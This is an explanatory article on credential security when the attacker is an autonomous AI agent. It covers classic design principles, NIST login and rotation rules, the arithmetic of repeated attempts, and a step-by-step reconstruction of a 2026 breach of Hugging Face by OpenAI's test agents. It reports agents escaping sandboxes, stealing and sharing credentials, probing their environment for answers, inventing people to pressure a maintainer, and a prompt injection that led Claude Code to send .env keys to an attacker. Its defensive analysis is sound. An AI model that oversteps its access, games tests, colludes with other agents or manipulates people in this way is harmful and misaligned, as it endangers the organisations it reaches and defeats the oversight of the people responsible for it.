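# Security rules for credentials when the attacker is an autonomous AI agent

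## Credentials and the rules written for human attackers

A credential is anything, such as a password, key or token, that proves to a computer system that its holder may do something. Most credentials contain a secret, a confidential value that gives access to anyone who copies it. People type some secrets at a login screen, while programs continually send others to each other without anyone watching.

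Engineers have been writing rules for protecting credentials since the 1960s and 1970s, when many people first shared one computer. The rules require limiting how fast anyone can guess a secret, replacing secrets at intervals, giving each holder as little access as possible, and recording who used what. Several of them work partly because human intruders get tired, can attend to only a few things at once, and would rather not be caught. An AI agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and chooses and carries out its own next steps, may have none of these limits. The more a rule relies on them, the more protection it loses against an attacker that lacks them.

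### One request, from stored secret to database

Suppose a small program runs every night and prints a report from a company's customer database. It runs in an execution environment, which is the container, virtual machine or process in which code runs, along with its files, memory and settings. The database is on another machine and requires a valid credential, in this case a long random password. Since nobody is there at night to type the password, it has to be stored where the program can read it.

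The easiest place is a plain-text file next to the program, often with the name .env. The program can open that file itself, or the software that launches the program can read the file and pass the password on as an environment variable, a named setting that a process receives when it starts and hands down to every process it starts in turn. A more careful company uses a secret store, also called a vault: a separate service that holds secrets and releases them under rules. On all of these routes the password ends up in the program's memory, because the program must send it. (A credential broker avoids this by adding the secret to the outgoing request from outside.)

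The database then performs two checks, authentication and authorization, which UT Austin's *Protecting secrets*, a 2026 lecture, explains with an airport gate. Authentication establishes who the traveller is, with the passport as evidence. Authorization determines what the traveller may do now, based on the boarding pass. The general word for the traveller is a principal, an identity that the system can tell apart from others. In the database example, the principal is the report program's account. The database authenticates the account by comparing the password with its own record, then looks up the account's permissions, which might allow it only to read the customer table.

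Neither check establishes how the sender got the password. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, describes such systems as ticket-based. A guard compares a ticket with what it expects but has no information about how the holder got it. Such a ticket is now called a bearer token, a credential that works for anyone who holds it, without further proof of identity. A password in a file has the same weakness. One attempt to remove this weakness is a bound credential, which works only together with a private key kept on a particular machine or device.

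Someone could copy the nightly report's credentials from many places. Version-control software can skip the .env file, which keeps it out of the shared code history, but UT Austin points out that editors, backups, build tools and logs may still copy it. Restricting the file to one user account leaves it readable by every process running under that account. A script that writes the password to a temporary file leaves the file behind if it crashes before deleting it. Environment variables are better because they disappear when the processes that hold them end, but child processes inherit them whether they need them or not. In the lecture's example, a tool that converts PDF files needs one key but receives three because all three were in the same file.

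The lecture recommends keeping only an encrypted file on disk for each service and decrypting it straight into the environment of a single named command. Code that can read the decryption key can still get the credentials, so the key now needs protecting. The lecture acknowledges that its method is a guardrail and not a real boundary against such code.

The system that checks a password also has to keep some record of it. A well-built system stores only a hash, the output of a calculation that is easy to run but very hard to reverse. A thief who steals the hashes has to guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. The thief can do this on their own computers, where any limits set by the login screen don't apply.

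### Rules that restrict access

Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles, which they regarded more as warnings than as absolute rules. One of them, open design, explains why credentials matter so much. It holds that a system should stay secure even when attackers know exactly how it works. Security then depends on protecting specific keys and passwords, which is easier than keeping a design secret.

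Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the access its job requires. If a reporting program can read only one table, a thief with its password can read only that table. This works equally well against slow and fast attackers and requires no assumption about who they are. But administrators tend to leave small amounts of unnecessary access in place because they assume nobody will bother to combine them. Using access to one system to reach another, called lateral movement, takes patience because the intruder has to read unfamiliar configuration files, test what each discovered key opens, and give up on most of the keys. An intruder with unlimited patience can make more use of the same unnecessary access.

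Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of the common shortcut of remembering the result of an earlier check to save time, because the permission may have changed since. A service takes this shortcut when it accepts a token for an hour without rechecking the permission. Like least privilege, complete mediation works however long the attacker keeps trying, provided the builders have found every path to the objects. The same tutorial reports that penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems of the day all found paths the builders had missed.

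Separation of privilege means requiring two keys instead of one, held by different people, programs or organisations, as with bank deposit boxes. It is close to what auditors call separation of duties. An attacker has to deceive or rob both holders, which for a human attacker roughly doubles the effort and the chance that somebody reports something odd. The benefit disappears if the keys are kept together, as when two passwords are stored in one configuration file and anyone who can read the file gets both.

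### Rules that depend on the attacker's resources

Saltzer and Schroeder took two further ideas from the protection of buildings and safes, though they thought both applied only imperfectly to computers. The first is to compare the effort needed to get past a defence, called the work factor, with the resources of the likely attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. They thought it might be adequate against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but would be a minor obstacle to someone with a computer that tries a million a second.

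Later figures fall between those cases. Brand and Makey (1985), in *Department of Defense Password Management Guideline*, measured 8.5 guesses a minute over a slow dial-up line. At that rate, trying every four-letter password takes 37 days. Openwall, a computer security project, quotes Robert Morris and Ken Thompson's 1978 account of Unix passwords, in which checking one guess against a stolen hash took about 1.25 milliseconds. At that speed, 800 guesses a second, the same search takes under ten minutes. At a million guesses a second, it takes less than half a second. The passwords are the same in every case, so their strength has always depended partly on how fast the attacker can guess.

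Brand and Makey put this into a formula. Let L be the lifetime of a password, R the number of guesses an attacker can make per unit of time, and S the number of possible passwords. The probability P that the attacker guesses it within its lifetime is then

P = (L × R) / S

as long as S is larger than L × R. At 8.5 guesses a minute an attacker gets 12,240 a day, or about 4.5 million in a year. To hold the risk to one in a million, S must be about 4.5 trillion, and nine random letters are enough. Halving the lifetime to six months still calls for nine letters after rounding. Length therefore does far more than frequent replacement, and R, the term that describes the attacker, is a measurement of one telephone line in the 1980s.

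Protections range from friction to hard barriers. Friction makes an attack slow or tedious but not impossible. A hard barrier remains effective however many attempts an attacker makes. One example is a random 256-bit key, since a billion machines each trying a trillion keys a second would need more than 10⁴⁸ years to try them all. Another is keeping the secret out of the place the attacker has reached. The four-letter password was friction, and so are many defences that look sturdier, such as obscure file locations and networks that take a long time to map. These defences lose value when attempts take little effort and run in parallel.

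Saltzer and Schroeder doubted work factor for a different reason. An attacker facing a hard barrier looks for a programming mistake or waits for a hardware fault, and nobody could reliably say how long that would take. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a later commentary, connects their doubt to the "tiger teams" of the early 1970s, which tested systems by breaking in and kept finding flaws. Similarly, the US standards institute NIST says in its 2020 *Recommendation for Key Management* that breaking into a system that holds a cryptographic key may take an adversary less time and money than attacking the cryptography. Searching for a way around the barrier is the part of the work that an agent can do, so the time it takes, which was the hardest quantity to estimate in 1975, is also the one most likely to have changed.

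Locking an account after failed logins increases the work factor for an attacker who is guessing. Brand and Makey recommended allowing between one attempt a second and one a minute, and alerting an operator after five failures in a row, though they did not require the operator to act. The current US federal rules, NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, allow at most 100 consecutive failures on an account before the system must disable the password or other means of login. An attacker who makes 100 guesses at a random six-digit code has a one in 10,000 chance of success. Lockout is effective against an attacker who repeatedly guesses at one account, but weaker against one who spreads the guesses over many. It has no effect on an attacker who has copied the secret and can log in on the first try. Nor does it slow guessing against stolen hashes. For that case, NIST wants the hash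 calculation to deliberately take a lot of computation, and it openly accepts that attackers' resources will grow by calling for more computation as computers get faster.

Rotation is the replacement of secrets on a schedule. Brand and Makey's guideline set a maximum of one year between replacements, to cover thefts that nobody had noticed. According to ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners, many password rules that irritate people today go back to that guideline, which was written when access, threats and targets were different. NIST now forbids routine password changes for users and requires a change when there is evidence of compromise. Saltzer and Schroeder had already noticed that people who must keep learning new random passwords write them down.

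Rotation remains standard advice for the keys that machines use. NIST says its purposes include limiting the damage from a stolen key and the time available for breaking in to get it, and lists the adversary's skill and money among the factors that should set the interval. The 2025 draft revision of NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* suggests one to two years for private authentication keys and less than two years for keys that grant authorization. These are rough guidelines, and a system may well need shorter periods. With a one-year cycle, a thief who copies a key at a random moment has six months to use it, on average. That schedule gives some protection against an intruder who resells the key or returns to it occasionally over several years, but none against one who uses it within a minute of copying it.

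Compromise recording, the other idea from physical security, is meant to ensure that someone finds out when a break-in succeeds. Saltzer and Schroeder compared it to putting a very strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can still get the papers, but the damaged cabinet reveals the theft. They were sceptical of using the idea in computers, where a clever intruder can repair the damage, including any to the records. Copying a secret does no damage that could reveal the theft. Brand and Makey nevertheless wanted systems to show users the time and place of their last login and every failed attempt since, so that users could notice if someone else had used their account or tried to.

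Records help only if somebody reads them before the attacker has finished, which was reasonably likely when a break-in took days. They also deter people who have something to lose. The 1985 guideline recommended that users sign a statement acknowledging their responsibilities, and an employee who has signed one has a job and a reputation at stake. The person who sends an agent may still fear the police, but the agent itself has no career to protect, so a defender cannot count on it to hold back where a nervous human would.

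### The agent outside and the agent inside

All of this applies first to an agent that breaks in from outside. It starts with no valid credential, or perhaps one stolen password, and has to find a way in, learn the network's layout and collect more credentials. Each failed login or unusual connection gives defenders a chance to notice it. Friction and the hard barriers behind it both matter against this kind of attacker.

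An organisation's own agent starts from a very different position, because companies give agents access on purpose. An agent that writes software usually works in a developer's account, where it can read the files, run commands and reach the network. UT Austin describes such agents as acting "with the user's reach". The .env file from the example is one of the files in the folder. Nothing fails, so nothing triggers a lockout, and the log shows the developer's name. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the biggest complication of shared computers is that an intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user, and an organisation's own agent is a new form of that complication.

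Such an agent can misuse its access for two reasons. An attacker may steer it by prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the agent reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read API keys from a .env file and send them to an attacker's server, using a command that ran without human approval. The agent may also pursue its own task too far, with no attacker involved. In either case, the paper argues for treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing limits outside it, so that the protection does not depend on why the agent tried something forbidden.

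Least privilege and complete mediation are the obvious rules for this, but they are awkward to apply. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks an agent to comment on one numbered issue in a software project. The agent should be able to open that issue, write in its comment box and touch nothing else. Nobody could have specified these permissions in advance, because they depend on the request the user has just typed, and they change when the user next asks for a summary. A phone app has a fixed purpose that its developer can declare, but an agent's job may change every ten minutes, so it is tempting to grant it every permission it might ever need. Mediation is difficult for a related reason, since a check on individual clicks and keystrokes cannot easily tell a harmless comment from a harmful one.

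An AI agent can be both an insider and an outside attacker in the same incident. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* summarises a case in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, escaped their sandbox, an execution environment meant to keep the code inside it from reaching anything else. They compromised systems at OpenAI, which was running them, and at the AI platform Hugging Face, where they were outside intruders.

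## Which defences weaken when attempts are cheap and parallel

In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* how a new model searched widely used software for flaws and wrote working attacks on them. They warned that protections which rely mainly on "friction rather than hard barriers" may become considerably weaker against attackers who use such models, because many copies of a model running at once get through tedious steps quickly.

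Their tests on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, show both sides of the distinction. Several thousand scans turned up flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layered defences kept the model from turning any of them into a working remote attack. But when it started from an ordinary user account on the machine, the model took full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws, each of little use alone.

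The two kinds of protection are less distinct than the terms suggest. Carlini and colleagues count the random placement of the kernel's code and data in memory as a hard barrier. It leaves an attacker who can overwrite memory without a known target. Yet in some of the successful attacks, the model first used a separate flaw that revealed the location. Guessing does not weaken this barrier, but a leak removes it in one step. The same is true of a random 256-bit key stored in an unprotected file.

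### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt to get past a defence succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all of N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, a person who makes 50 attempts has about a 0.5% chance of succeeding at least once, while a group of agents that makes 20,000 attempts against the same defence has about an 86% chance.

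| Chance of success per attempt | 50 attempts | 20,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 86% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.005% | 2% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Attempts still cost money. Carlini and colleagues ran their search a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000, or under $20 a run. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. At those prices, 20,000 runs might cost $400,000, which would make little sense for a thief interested in one small firm. Trying a password costs almost nothing, so the large numbers in the table are far more realistic for logins than for searching for new software flaws.

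The formula also overstates the danger when attempts fail for a shared reason. Suppose one server in 10,000 has a flaw that any agent can exploit. Against a single server picked at random, 20,000 attempts have the same one in 10,000 chance of success as one attempt, because the server either has the flaw or does not. If each attempt targets a different server, the chance of at least one success is 86%. The formula is therefore more accurate for an attacker who will accept any victim than for one who wants a particular company.

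Attackers can reduce this overlap. Carlini and colleagues told each agent to concentrate on a different file, so that hundreds of agents would not all report the same bug.

If p is zero, more attempts make no difference. For example, an agent cannot copy a key out of an execution environment that never contained it. But a long run of failures does not prove that p is zero. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, p could still be as high as one in 1,000, since at that rate 3,000 failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time. The failed scans of the Linux kernel likewise only limit how high p could be, and only for the model that ran them. In another of Anthropic's experiments, the older model Opus 4.6 turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Both models faced a test version without the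 browser's usual sandbox. A better model raises p and also makes it worthwhile to increase N.

A defence that agents have no chance of beating can also send them looking for another way in. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face breach examined how its agents behaved on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can write working attacks. The 198 tasks that no model has ever solved are only 22% of the test's 898 tasks, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. Unable to solve these problems as intended, agents probed their surroundings for other sources of answers. Defenders who install a barrier that agents can't break should therefore expect agents to probe the systems around it more.

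### Hidden places and tedious routes

Obscurity, or relying on attackers not to know where something is or how it works, was already failing against people. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported that a small group of unauthorised users got into Mythos by guessing its online location. They knew the naming formats of Anthropic's earlier models from a data breach at another company. If a pattern allows 500 plausible names, an agent can try them all in minutes. An address containing a long random string would resist guessing, but it would then need to be protected like any other secret.

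Companies also get some obscurity from keeping their source code private. Mythos Preview could take a finished program, reconstruct a plausible version of its source code, look for flaws in the reconstruction and check them against the original. Anthropic used this method to find flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Other flaws survive because people assume someone has already looked for them. The model found one in the FreeBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 17 years. Carlini and colleagues point out that with enough agents, it becomes practical to search essentially every important file, including those a human expert would skip.

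Being too small or obscure to attract an attacker also protects an organisation less when an agent can scan thousands of systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model that could not reach the fictional target of a security exercise, scanned about 9,000 other targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. The model was not looking for that company in particular. If one system in 3,000 has an easily found weakness, a scan of 9,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one.

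A long, tedious attack route protects a system only while intruders give up partway. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs simulated networks in which an agent must complete a series of steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported significant improvement on these simulations in April 2026. A month later, a newer version of Mythos completed one network in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had finished before, in three of ten, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). If attempts are independent and each has a 30% chance of success, ten attempts will produce at least one success 97% of the time.

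An agent may also find a way to avoid most of the guessing. The attack on FreeBSD needed a value with about 4.3 billion possibilities, but the model found that the server would disclose most of the necessary information to anyone who requested it, which left only a few guesses. An estimate based on 4.3 billion guesses would not have predicted how long the attack would take.

Sign-up checks are a milder case of the same weakness, since they deter fake accounts mostly by being a nuisance. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a model set out to create an account on the public registry of Python software packages. It needed an email address, which at first seemed to require a phone number. It looked for a free number, tried several ways of getting money to buy one, gave up, and eventually found an email provider that didn't require one. Anthropic thought a human participant who had to go to such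 lengths would probably have realised that this was no longer an exercise.

### Login limits and weak passwords

The limit of 100 failed logins in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) applies to each account separately. An attacker with 10,000 account names can therefore make 99 wrong guesses on each, or 990,000 in total, without causing the system to disable any passwords.

An attacker has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing a single account's six-digit code within that limit. Across an employer's 10,000 accounts, the chance of guessing at least one code is 63%, so the limit protects each employee much better than it protects the employer. The attacker will usually need each account's password as well, because such codes normally serve as a second check.

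The count of failed attempts can also reset, because NIST says the system should disregard earlier failures once the real user logs in. If all 10,000 users log in every working day, an attacker can make up to 99 guesses per account each day. Over 250 working days, that is 24,750 guesses per account and about 248 million in total. These are upper limits. NIST lets agencies allow fewer failures, and a defender who counts failures across the whole organisation could notice a campaign of this size long before the year was over.

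If lockouts were permanent, an attacker could shut out the entire staff by failing logins on purpose. CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, which reproduces a separate NIST requirement on failed logins, explains that most automatic lockouts are temporary for this reason. A temporary lock slows guessing but doesn't stop it. If a system locks an account for 15 minutes after five failures, an attacker still gets 480 guesses a day per account, or 4.8 million a day over 10,000 accounts.

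How much these guesses achieve depends on the passwords. A password of fifteen random lower-case letters has about 1.7 × 10²¹ possibilities, so 248 million guesses have almost no chance of finding it. But most people do not choose random letters. If one user in 1,000 has a password among the attacker's first 99 guesses, an attacker who tries those guesses on 10,000 accounts will get into about ten of them without triggering a lockout.

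NIST tries to prevent this by requiring at least 15 characters when a password is the only check, and eight when there is another. Systems must also reject passwords on a blocklist of common, expected or already stolen ones. The list should be long enough to stop users from picking anything an attacker is likely to try before reaching the limit, and NIST sees little benefit in making it much longer. This reasoning still holds when an attacker spreads guesses over many accounts, because that gives no more guesses at any one of them. Resetting the count undermines it, because an attacker could then try nearly 25,000 passwords in a year, while a list matched to the formal limit covers only the 100 most likely.

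Weak passwords contributed to real intrusions by AI agents in 2026. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security evaluations and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. The models did not need any complex vulnerability. Anthropic lists weak passwords and services that required no login among the basic techniques they used, but does not specify which organisation had the weak passwords.

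Four of the six runs entered the same company, whose website shared a name with the fictional target. They extracted credentials for its applications and infrastructure and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the intrusion that followed the scan of 9,000 targets, the model read credentials from an exposed debug page. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had contacted had noticed anything.

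Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that figure is a poor estimate of p. The four runs against one company shared a scenario and a misleading name, so they were far from independent. The models were also trying to solve an exercise, and an attacker who sent agents after real companies would presumably see a higher rate. The incidents show that a model can get into an organisation through faults that have been on security checklists for decades.

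### Attempts that build on each other

The attempts described so far each started from nothing. Agents can also leave things for one another, as happened in an AISI exercise in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge by seven models, with internet access deliberately open and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread over ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

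One agent did most of the work behind these nine cases in a single sustained effort. It left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these accounts, which spared them the tedious work of setting up their own.

In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance. A reviewer's scepticism is also a form of friction, since the reviewer has to be right about every submission, however many invented people argue for it.

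Agents that share their progress can need far fewer attempts to complete an attack with several steps. Suppose a route has two steps and each try at a step succeeds one time in 100. An attacker who has to start again after every failure needs 10,000 attempts on average to get through both. If agents share what they find, they need about 100 tries to get past the first step, and all of them can then start from there, so they need about 100 more for the second, or 200 in total. With three such steps, sharing reduces the average from 1 million to 300. In general, for two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, it reduces the average from 1/(p₁ × p₂) to 1/p₁ + 1/p₂.

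The comparison exaggerates the difference between a person and an agent, because human intruders also keep the progress they have made. But one person can follow only a few leads from each new position, while a group of agents can follow all of them at once. Earlier progress saves work only as long as the first result stays useful, for example until a stolen credential expires.

In its August report, OpenAI drew a similar conclusion about threat models, the descriptions of likely attackers that organisations use to plan their defences. It advised organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, proceeds one step at a time, or is limited by how much its operators can attend to and coordinate. Agents can share discoveries and combine flaws, credentials and permissions into attack routes that people miss when they assess each weakness separately. In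 the July breach, one agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them where other agents could find them.

Organisations that rate each weakness by itself and leave the minor ones for later can miss attacks that combine several of them. A list of 40 minor weaknesses contains 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three. Most of these combinations are of no use to an attacker, and a human team would examine only the few that looked promising. Agents can test many more.

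OpenAI recommends several overlapping but independent controls for each security goal, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. Three controls that each let through one attempt in 100 would together let through one in a million, if they fail for different reasons and the attacker must pass all three in the same attempt. If one administrator account can switch off all three, an attacker who steals that account can remove them all. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had been relying largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, no other control blocked the models from reaching the internet.

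### Whether the rules themselves need to change

Some security companies see little new in these attacks. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, wrote that if the attacker's identity were removed, the Hugging Face incident report "could have come from any breach retrospective of the past decade". An intruder took credentials from one compromised system and used them to move into others. GitGuardian's recommended remedies, such as shorter-lived credentials with narrower permissions, work the same way against a person or a model. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, agrees that the techniques were familiar and thinks it matters surprisingly little what kind of attacker is involved.

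They are right about the techniques, but the repeated-attempts formula concerns how often a familiar technique will work when somebody can try it many more times. Kaspersky, another security company, takes this middle position in *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*. It found nothing new in the methods but thinks that easy trial and error changes which attacks are worth attempting. A human attacker might test five routes where an agent tests 500, though these numbers are illustrative and Kaspersky did not measure them. If each route has a one in 1,000 chance of working, the chance of success is 0.5% with five routes and 39% with 500. Kaspersky expects that weaknesses security teams had dismissed as theoretical will become active threats.

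McKerchar accepts that agents make attackers faster. Sophos analysts found an attacker using a dozen AI agents to test ways of evading security software. The agents produced nearly 80 modules, covering more than 70 techniques, in days instead of weeks. But he is reassured that agents make a lot of noise. The Hugging Face intrusion triggered existing detections, and he sees no public body of expertise from which a model could learn stealth.

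Failed attempts help defenders only if somebody responds to them. According to Kaspersky, Hugging Face's defences blocked many of the agent's attempts over several days, but nobody reacted, and the agent kept trying until something worked. Many failed attempts can also hide the few that matter. Kaspersky recommends automatically raising an alert's priority as the number of blocked attempts grows, and investigating when hundreds of logins fail within ten minutes across several systems. The organisations in Anthropic's disclosure that had noticed nothing are further evidence against relying on an agent to reveal itself.

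OpenAI writes that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as before. It also says that such groups greatly increase what attackers can do and make stricter controls necessary. OpenAI has an obvious interest in how people interpret a breach that its own agents carried out, but its position here fits the older theory well. Saltzer and Schroeder's work factor already required comparing the effort an attack takes with the attacker's resources. Defenders don't need a new principle, but they do need to repeat that comparison, because the result has changed for defences such as a hidden address or a weak password. They also need to stop treating friction as a hard barrier, although it can still give someone time to respond.

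The clearest change in practice is that defenders check more often. OpenAI argues that establishing a security guarantee once is no longer enough, because systems change constantly and agents may quickly find an accidental gap. It wants organisations to have their own AI agents continually try to break the guarantees they depend on. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dates from April 2026, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular discovered until late July that the supposedly sealed environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model under test try to escape first, under close human supervision.

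## How agents gathered and used credentials in the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that anyone can upload. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They had to exploit software flaws to get in and run their own code there. After that, they advanced mostly by reading credentials that were already accessible to them and using them as the rightful holders would have.

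OpenAI ran the test, ExploitGym, with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents had none of the filters, standing instructions or automatic reviews of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products, and no person directed their steps. In later experiments, OpenAI found that restoring the product setup could make such attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. The incident is therefore good evidence of what capable agents can do with the credentials they find, but not of how often released products would do it.

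Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. In a commentary named after the timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) concluded that the best models without guardrails will find an exploit if one exists. If that is even roughly right, it matters a great deal which credentials an exploited program can read. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to the timeline, so the timeline and OpenAI's August report are not fully independent.

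Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, give a third account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on about 1,300 transcripts they studied at OpenAI's offices. The researchers took no payment, though OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report. They attribute about 95% of the agents to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and warn that it made errors.

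### How much the agents did

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The first action took place at 02:28 on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July (all times are in UTC). The daily counts come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

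| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a channel for commands |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Taking over workers and spreading through Hugging Face's clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network and to reach source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

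Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs on an outside server that the agents had taken over, so the true total is probably higher. The agents spent only about two and a half of the four and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. Most of the actions achieved nothing. *Every credential was a read* (2026), by Delinea, a company that sells credential management, counts only 271 actions, about 1.5% of the total, in the phases when the agents moved through the internal network.

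### Credentials that strangers had left in public

The agents first needed a place to work outside OpenAI. On 9 July they took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without a login. That evening they found a leaked credential for an account at another service in a public archive of pasted text. Forty-five minutes later they were using it to upload files, and they went on to store attack tools and more stolen credentials in the account.

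The 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials were user tokens, which an agent found at 09:41 on 10 July in a public dataset on Hugging Face. They still worked, and the agent checked that the accounts could write to the platform before it shared the tokens. Wijk and colleagues describe the same discovery at about the same time but mention only two working credentials, so the two counts may refer to different things.

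These were ordinary users' tokens and gave no access to Hugging Face's internal systems. They let the agents upload datasets and make requests as people with established accounts. Some agents also tried to register accounts or request private datasets, and Hugging Face rejected some as bots because their traffic came from an OpenAI server. One agent chose a particular stolen token for a request because the account looked more established and so more likely to get approval.

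If the tokens had expired quickly, or if Hugging Face had cancelled them once they appeared in public, this step of the attack would not have been possible. Least privilege would also have helped, since a read-only token cannot be used to upload. But anyone can open a Hugging Face account, and a persistent agent would probably have managed to do so eventually. Without the 14 tokens, the attack would have been slower but might still have succeeded.

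The agents regularly looked for exposed credentials. In May, agents in an unrelated OpenAI training run found six exposed Hugging Face user tokens and used them to create a repository. According to Delinea, in July the agents used exposed credentials for four accounts at four other services.

### The secrets in a worker's environment

When someone uploads a dataset to Hugging Face, a program called a worker processes it so that visitors can preview the contents. The worker runs in Hugging Face's production systems and takes instructions from a settings file that the uploader writes. At 04:35 on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a worker return files from its execution environment instead of ordinary data. Three minutes later, the worker exposed its environment variables.

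They contained keys for cloud services and a fixed password for an internal database. The agent also obtained the worker's source code, which showed how the system handled uploaded settings. The agent had not yet run any of its own code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before the investigation was complete, described both entry routes as ways of running code, but the later timeline showed that the first only allowed the agent to read files.

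The secrets were readable because the worker needed them for its job, and a process can always read its own environment variables. Any flaw that lets an attacker choose a file for the process to return can therefore expose them. Hugging Face kept a list of web addresses that workers could fetch data from, and this list had blocked earlier attempts to get cloud credentials over the network. But the list did not cover files on the worker itself, which was a gap in complete mediation.

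Closing that path would have stopped this disclosure, but the agents found a second flaw later the same day. Keeping the secrets out of any environment that processes strangers' files would have been more reliable, because the same flaw would then have given the agents some source code but no credentials.

Regularly replacing the database password would probably not have kept the agents out. They logged in with it at 19:59, more than 15 hours after the worker first disclosed it. A password that lasted an hour would have expired long before then, but by 19:59 agents could run commands inside the workers, so they could probably have read the new one.

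### From one worker to the machine beneath it

The second flaw let an agent run its first command on a worker at 16:07 on 11 July. Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers. One agent's script sent back temporary cloud credentials as soon as it started on an infected worker.

These credentials came from the metadata service, an internal address provided by cloud companies where programs on a rented machine can get short-lived credentials without storing any. The credentials belong to the whole machine, which usually has more access than any one program on it. Hugging Face had not blocked programs inside containers from using the service, so code running in a worker could request the machine's credentials. The company has since blocked this access for all its workloads.

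The credentials were temporary, but the agents used them before they expired. They were also bearer tokens, and Delinea reports that agents used them from two outside hosting providers. The machine could not have been at either provider, but the system did not check for this when deciding whether to accept the credentials.

Hugging Face runs its programs with Kubernetes, software that manages containers across a group of machines called a cluster. With the machine's credentials, the agents could identify themselves to the cluster as that machine. They then had the cluster issue 24-hour tokens in the name of a storage component that was allowed to start containers anywhere in the cluster. (An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol obtained similar machine credentials but got less far because the cluster refused its broader requests.) By 19:53, an agent had started a container with full control over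 the machine it ran on.

Least privilege would have stopped this part of the attack at two points. The worker didn't need the machine's credentials, and the storage component's permission to start containers everywhere was far too broad. Hugging Face also had no rule to reject containers that asked for such extensive control. Delinea considers blocking the metadata service the most useful single change at any point in the attack, and notes that it requires only configuration, not a purchase. Delinea has products to sell, so its recommendation of a change that requires no purchase is fairly persuasive.

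### One object with 136 keys

Between 20:23 and 21:32 on 11 July, the agents read secrets that the cluster stored for its programs. One stored object contained 136 keys. Hugging Face wrote that everything that followed on that day and the next "descends from it".

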